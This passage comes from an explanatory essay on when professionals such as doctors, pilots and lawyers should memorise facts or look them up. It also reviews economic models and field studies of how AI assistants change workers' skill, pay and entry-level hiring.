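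The computer science conference STOC is dealing with the same problem among professionals. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under experimental rules for 2027, authors may use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are also public and carry the authors' names.

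In the past, a correct and difficult proof was fairly good evidence that its authors understood it, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. The video substitutes for that evidence. It doesn't require anyone to work without AI or to remember the whole proof. It is a weaker test than an oral exam with follow-up questions, because an author could rehearse it or even read out an explanation written by AI. But the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, far too many for a committee to question every author.

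### Back to the doctor's doses

The junior doctor can borrow from all of these professions, though no single one of them is a good model for everything she prescribes.

| What she may need | How long she has | What tells her she needs it | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adrenaline dose for a severe allergic reaction | Seconds | The patient's collapse | In her head, with a card on the emergency trolley |
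| The antibiotic dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram | Minutes | The prescription she is writing | In the reference, though regular use will teach it to her |
| The fact that weak kidneys call for a smaller dose | Minutes | Possibly nothing | In her head |
| The exact kidney result at which to reduce the dose | Minutes | Knowing that kidneys matter | In the reference |
| Emergency doses for a child already on the ward | Hours | The child's admission | On a card by the bed, after a colleague has checked it |

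Whether professionals need to memorise something or can look it up depends on how long they have to act. The seriousness of a mistake doesn't settle it, because lawyers look things up to avoid serious mistakes and pilots memorise some steps for the same reason. A doctor with ten minutes to spare can check a dangerous dose, but she needs to know it already when she has only ten seconds to act.

A clinician should spend her revision time first on doses that are both rare and urgent, because how often she uses a dose is a poor guide to whether she should revise it. Pilots likewise drill steps that they may never need.

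Checking a patient's kidney function before prescribing is like an unstarred topic in the bar exam. The doctor has to recognise the issue herself, because the prescription form may not include a reminder to check the kidney result, but she can look up the number in the guidelines. If the number changes, she will find the new one, while a doctor who had memorised the old one might go on using it for years.

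Like the landing speeds, the doses on the child's card are worked out in advance, because they depend on body weight and a crisis is a bad time to do arithmetic. Emergency departments already use a similar method for children they have never seen before. Staff lay a coloured strip called the Broselow tape beside the child and read the doses from the section that matches the child's length.

A hospital that adopts such a list should treat it as a set of guesses, since most professions have never tested theirs. It could at least check whether its doctors remember the doses in the first row by giving them a surprise test some months after their training, as Au did with the pilots.

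## Who gains and who loses skill

A hospital doesn't need every doctor to know every dose, as long as someone on the staff knows each one and the others can reach that person. A junior doctor who rings the pharmacist about a hard case doesn't have to learn the answer, but she takes up the pharmacist's time. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model of how a firm should strike this balance, in which workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones to specialists. The model predicts that workers will learn less when asking gets easier and more when learning gets easier, and an AI assistant could make either one easier.

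### The point where asking becomes cheaper

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, describe a simple model with two levels, workers and managers. For each problem, the firm can either pay for a worker to learn the solution or have her ask a manager every time it comes up. Learning a solution costs the same however often she uses it, so she should learn to solve the most common problems first.

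Suppose she learns the first *z* problems on the list, which make up a share *F*(*z*) of all the problems she meets. Each one costs *a* to learn. A manager takes *h* hours to answer a question, and each of those hours costs the firm *m*. The firm then pays, for each worker:

> *a* × *z* + *h* × *m* × (1 − *F*(*z*))

Learning one more problem adds *a* to this total. It also saves the cost of asking, *h* × *m*, as often as the problem comes up, which is its frequency *f*(*z*). She should go on learning until the two amounts are equal:

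> *a* = *f*(*z*) × *h* × *m*

At the cutoff, in other words, the cost of learning a problem equals its frequency times the cost of asking about it.

In an invented example, a ward uses 200 drugs. The junior doctor prescribes the most common one 100 times a year, the next 50 times, the third 33 times, and so on down the list. Learning and remembering a dose takes her 20 minutes a year. Calling the pharmacist takes five minutes of the pharmacist's time, which costs the hospital twice as much as hers. Two calls therefore cost as much as the 20 minutes she spends on a dose, so she should learn every dose she needs at least twice a year, which means those of the 50 most common drugs.

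| | Doses she should learn | Calls per year | Pharmacist's time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 138 | 11.5 hours |
| Calls take half as long | 25 | 206 | 8.6 hours |
| Learning takes half as long | 100 | 69 | 5.8 hours |

Shorter calls halve the number of doses worth learning, and faster learning doubles it. The exact proportions depend on the invented frequencies, but the direction of each change does not. With shorter calls, the pharmacist answers more questions in less total time, and so could serve more doctors. With other frequencies, though, the extra calls could take more time than shortening the calls saves.

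The earlier rule for a single fact also applies when a person asks a colleague instead of checking a file, but asking takes more of the colleague's time than the asker's. A doctor who considers only her own time will therefore ring the pharmacist too often and learn fewer doses than would be best for the hospital.

### Ambassadors, nurses and factory managers

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two predictions with real jobs. A century ago, an ambassador to a distant country could decide matters of war and peace, because consulting the government at home was difficult. Ambassadors today make few major decisions because communication is easier. But nurses can diagnose many complaints that once needed a highly skilled doctor, because information is easier to get.

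"Learning" here covers whatever lets the nurse solve a problem without asking a person, including a database she consults each time. A drug reference makes learning easier in this sense, even if she never remembers a dose. An AI assistant is harder to classify because she can use it as a reference or as a specialist that solves the problem for her.

Bloom and colleagues tested the predictions by combining interviews at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries with records of the firms' software. Interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether factory workers set their own pace and divided up their own tasks.

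Plant managers had more freedom in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that combines a company's data on orders, stocks, staff and money. They had less freedom in firms with an intranet, an internal network that makes it easier to consult headquarters. Workers made more decisions themselves where they had software for computer-aided design and manufacturing. Intranets seemed to reduce workers' freedom too, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

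The opposite signs are good evidence for the model. If computers mattered mainly because they helped departments coordinate, intranets should have given plant managers more freedom, not less. Firms that already trusted their managers might have bought different software, so the researchers used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the market leader in planning software, is based. Firms nearer the town were more likely to have planning software, and their managers had more freedom, though the link between distance and freedom was only weakly significant.

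The effects were small, however. If the share of firms with planning software rose from 34% to about 54%, the model would predict managers' freedom to increase by 0.04 standard deviations. The study measured who made the decisions, not what anyone knew. Workers who decide more have probably learned more, at least in the broad sense, but the study didn't test them without the software.

In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg (2006) extended the model to cover pay. They found that less skilled people learn and earn relatively less when they can pass their problems to others than when everybody works alone. Easier communication then lets the best experts answer questions for more people, which raises the experts' pay. It also makes the people who ask more alike, because their own knowledge matters less.

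Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, use this to explain American wages after the mid-1980s, when the gap between top and middle wages grew and the gap between middle and bottom wages shrank slightly. The better-known explanation is that computers took over routine tasks from middle-wage workers. The two explanations are compatible, and the wage figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

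### An AI in the specialist's place

If asking an AI takes almost no time or effort, the cutoff rule implies that the doctor should learn hardly any doses, apart from those she needs when she can't ask and whatever she needs to judge the answers.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a Garicano-style model and works out who would earn more. Each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1 and can solve any problem up to that difficulty. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work, and more knowledgeable people help with the problems they can't solve. The AI also has a fixed level of knowledge, but firms can run as many copies as they have computers for.

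Who benefits from AI depends on whether it can only give advice or can also do the work itself. An AI that only advises benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it gives them cheap help without competing with them. It may lower the pay of the most knowledgeable people, whose advice it replaces.

An AI that works on its own helps the most knowledgeable people most, because they can direct large numbers of cheap AI workers. If it is only about as good as an ordinary worker, the least knowledgeable people can lose in two ways: they compete with it for routine work, and they get worse help because the best experts supervise AI instead. If it is as good as the experts, the least knowledgeable also gain. People whose knowledge just matches the AI's always lose. Total output is higher when the AI can work alone, so a government that forbade this would give up some output to reduce inequality.

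If the AI can solve every problem, however, even the most knowledgeable people lose, because nobody needs their help.

Ide and Talamàs treat people's knowledge as fixed, so their model describes who earns more, not who becomes more skilled. A beginner who does better work with an AI's help counts as gaining, even if she learns nothing. They also point out that most experiments on AI at work have tested AI that advises workers. Those results may not apply to the many newer systems that carry out whole tasks.

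### Beginners gain most in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In the 2023 version of the study, beginners and less skilled agents resolved 34% more problems per hour with the assistant.

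The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which an agent has rarely seen but which are common enough for the assistant to have learned from. These are the problems that a worker in Garicano's model would take to a manager. Customers did ask to speak to a manager less often.

Some of the gain seems to have come from learning, because agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster when it broke down than they had before they got it. In the experiments with programmers and students, by contrast, people learned less with AI. The difference may be that a support agent sees a good reply, sends it, and soon meets a similar question again.

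A randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a similar pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it. These agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, but having the assistant cut the time they took to identify the problem by 7.9% and raised their average rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It made no clear difference to how many customers came back with the same problem within three days, so customers seem to have liked the service better without getting better solutions.

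Agents with low ratings before the trial gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant stayed away from each chat for longer and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well, which could happen even if its advice was good.

### Consultants and shopkeepers

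Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks, including inventing and marketing a new shoe, the consultants with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%.

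The researchers also designed a task that they expected the AI to get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone was misleading, and consultants needed the notes to interpret it correctly. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. A current model might well solve this case, but the result still shows that trained professionals will follow a persuasive wrong answer on a problem that most of their colleagues could solve alone.

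In Kenya, the pattern among beginners and experts was reversed. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Nicholas Otis and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 small-business owners. Some were randomly given an AI adviser on WhatsApp, also built on GPT-4, and the others got a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser made no difference to performance on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did about 15% better with it, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

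### Whether the user has to judge the answer

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the business owners had to judge the advice and the support agents mostly didn't. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a particular question, and company procedures limit what she can offer. If the suggestion is wrong, the customer will often say so within a minute. An owner who asks how to increase sales gets several reasonable ideas, such as cutting prices or advertising more. She has to choose the one that suits her shop, and may not know for months whether she chose well.

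The consultants also fit this account. The less skilled among them gained most when the AI's work was good enough to use, but AI became a handicap when a consultant had to notice that its answer was wrong. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments fits too. When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two tended to improve on both, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person tended to worsen its results. People who know more than the AI can presumably tell when to overrule it. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of these experiments used simpler systems from before today's language models.

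Other explanations are possible. Otis and colleagues found from the owners' messages that struggling owners had asked for help with much harder problems. Struggling owners may also lack the money to carry out good advice. Neither study varied how much judgment the same task required, which would be the best way to test the explanation based on judgment.

Judgment will also matter less as answers improve. The law professors' comparison suggests that a student with a question on contract law would already do well in most cases to accept the AI's answer. If the adviser in Kenya had been right nearly every time, the struggling owners might have gained most by following it.

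### Expert and inexpert parts of a job

Whether a tool raises or lowers the value of a worker's skill also depends on which part of the job it takes over. David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, distinguish tools that automate the expert parts of a job from those that automate the inexpert parts. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of a taxi driver's work, which was knowing the streets. More people could then do the job, and drivers who had spent years learning the city lost much of their advantage. Software that filled in a pharmacist's forms would instead leave her with the hard questions, which fewer people can answer. Her skill would then be worth more, though the hospital might need fewer pharmacists.

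Autor and Thompson tested this on four decades of American data. They estimated the expertise each task required from how specialised the words in its description were. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations where machines had removed the inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where machines had removed the expert ones. For example, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers, but accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid.

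The same task can be skilled work in one job and simple work in another. Looking up a common dose, for example, takes skill for a new nurse but is trivial for a pharmacist. If an AI does it, the nurse becomes easier to replace, while the pharmacist has more time for difficult cases. Trainee pharmacists also lose some of the simple work they would have started with.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Beginners in a profession mostly do the work that needs the least expertise. If AI takes over that work, a firm may have little left for beginners to do. The economists Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for signs of this in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to mid-2025. In the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release in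 late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew.

Other data support this. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found that American firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment compared with other firms, mainly by hiring less rather than by dismissing staff. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of job advertisements that found fewer openings for entry-level office work and more for executives after ChatGPT's release.

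But interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Firms that need to save money often stop hiring beginners first, with or without AI. The payroll researchers found much the same pattern when they left out technology firms, which weakens this explanation. Still, the decline began oddly soon after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had changed how they worked.

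In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records up to 2024, and found that AI chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or hours. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues wrote that the expected shift of human work towards specifying tasks and checking results was "barely visible in field labor-market data".

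If AI is reducing the number of beginners, it may also reduce the number of experts later. Many professions train people by giving them simple work beside someone more experienced. Matt Beane (2019) described how this changed when American hospitals began using surgical robots. Surgeons need a trainee's hands in open surgery but can do nearly everything alone with a robot, so many trainees mostly watched. Ide and Talamàs report that, more recently, Beane and Callen Anthony found that junior analysts in investment banks had less and less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors used to do.

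Firms also have little incentive to solve this problem. A beginner costs more than she produces for a while, and her simple work used to cover part of that cost. Once she is an expert, a competitor can hire her. Each firm may therefore save money by training fewer people and hiring experts from other firms, even though every firm will need experts in ten years.

This won't necessarily end in a shortage. Scarcer experts would command higher pay, which would make more people willing to train. AI could also let beginners start on harder work sooner. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey by Litera, which sells legal software, in which lawyers who work on company mergers said that document-review software had freed junior lawyers for legal analysis and client meetings. Better AI might also reduce how many experts a profession needs. It is too early to tell from the employment figures which of these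 possibilities is right, because someone who missed a first job in 2023 wouldn't have become an expert until about the 2030s.

### When a whole group drops a skill

Krakauer, whose model of individual skill has two stable states, argues that the same can happen to a population. In a second model, *y* is the share of people who keep a skill, and the rest rely on a tool. People switch to whichever choice costs less:

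> Rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − *y*)(cost of relying on the tool − cost of keeping the skill)

Keeping the skill costs 11.2 units, of which 10 are for learning it. Relying on the tool costs 1.6 when it works and 14 when it fails. The chance of failure, *q*, is 0.6 × *y*, so it rises from zero when nobody keeps the skill to 60% when everybody does. Krakauer's reason is that a tool with few users is less reliable. He also assumes that people dislike risk, and so count a possible failure for more than its average cost:

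> Cost of relying on the tool = 2 × log[(1 − *q*)e^0.8 + *q*e^7]

With these numbers, the two choices are equally good when the tool fails about a quarter of the time, which happens when 41% of people keep the skill. If the population starts with more than 41% keeping it, the tool has too few users to be reliable, and eventually everybody learns the skill. If it starts with fewer, the tool keeps improving and eventually nobody keeps the skill.

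Krakauer's numbers don't support his claim that a society can be trapped in dependence even where it would be better off if most people had the skill. When nobody keeps the skill, the tool never fails, and everyone loses 1.6 units instead of 11.2. Dependence is a trap only if it causes some harm that the equations leave out, such as a rare breakdown that affects everybody at once. The skilled outcome also depends on people's dislike of risk. The average loss from relying on the tool never exceeds about 9 units, so people who cared only about the average would always give up the skill.

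He calls the evidence for this model "strong", but it comes from research on machines replacing workers, which doesn't measure whether the population lost a skill.

The assumption about failures matters most. It suits a tool that improves as more people use it. But some tools depend on skilled people to maintain them and catch their mistakes, as a hospital's prescribing software depends on pharmacists. Such tools would fail more often as the skill became rarer. If the chance of failure rises from zero when everyone has the skill to 60% when nobody does, and the other numbers stay the same, the two extremes are no longer stable. The population settles with about 59% of people keeping the skill, whatever share had it at the start, because the skill becomes more worth having as fewer people have it.

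That correction works only if people notice the failures and can still learn the skill. If a hospital discovered its software's mistakes after its last experienced pharmacist had retired, it would have to find someone elsewhere to train a replacement.
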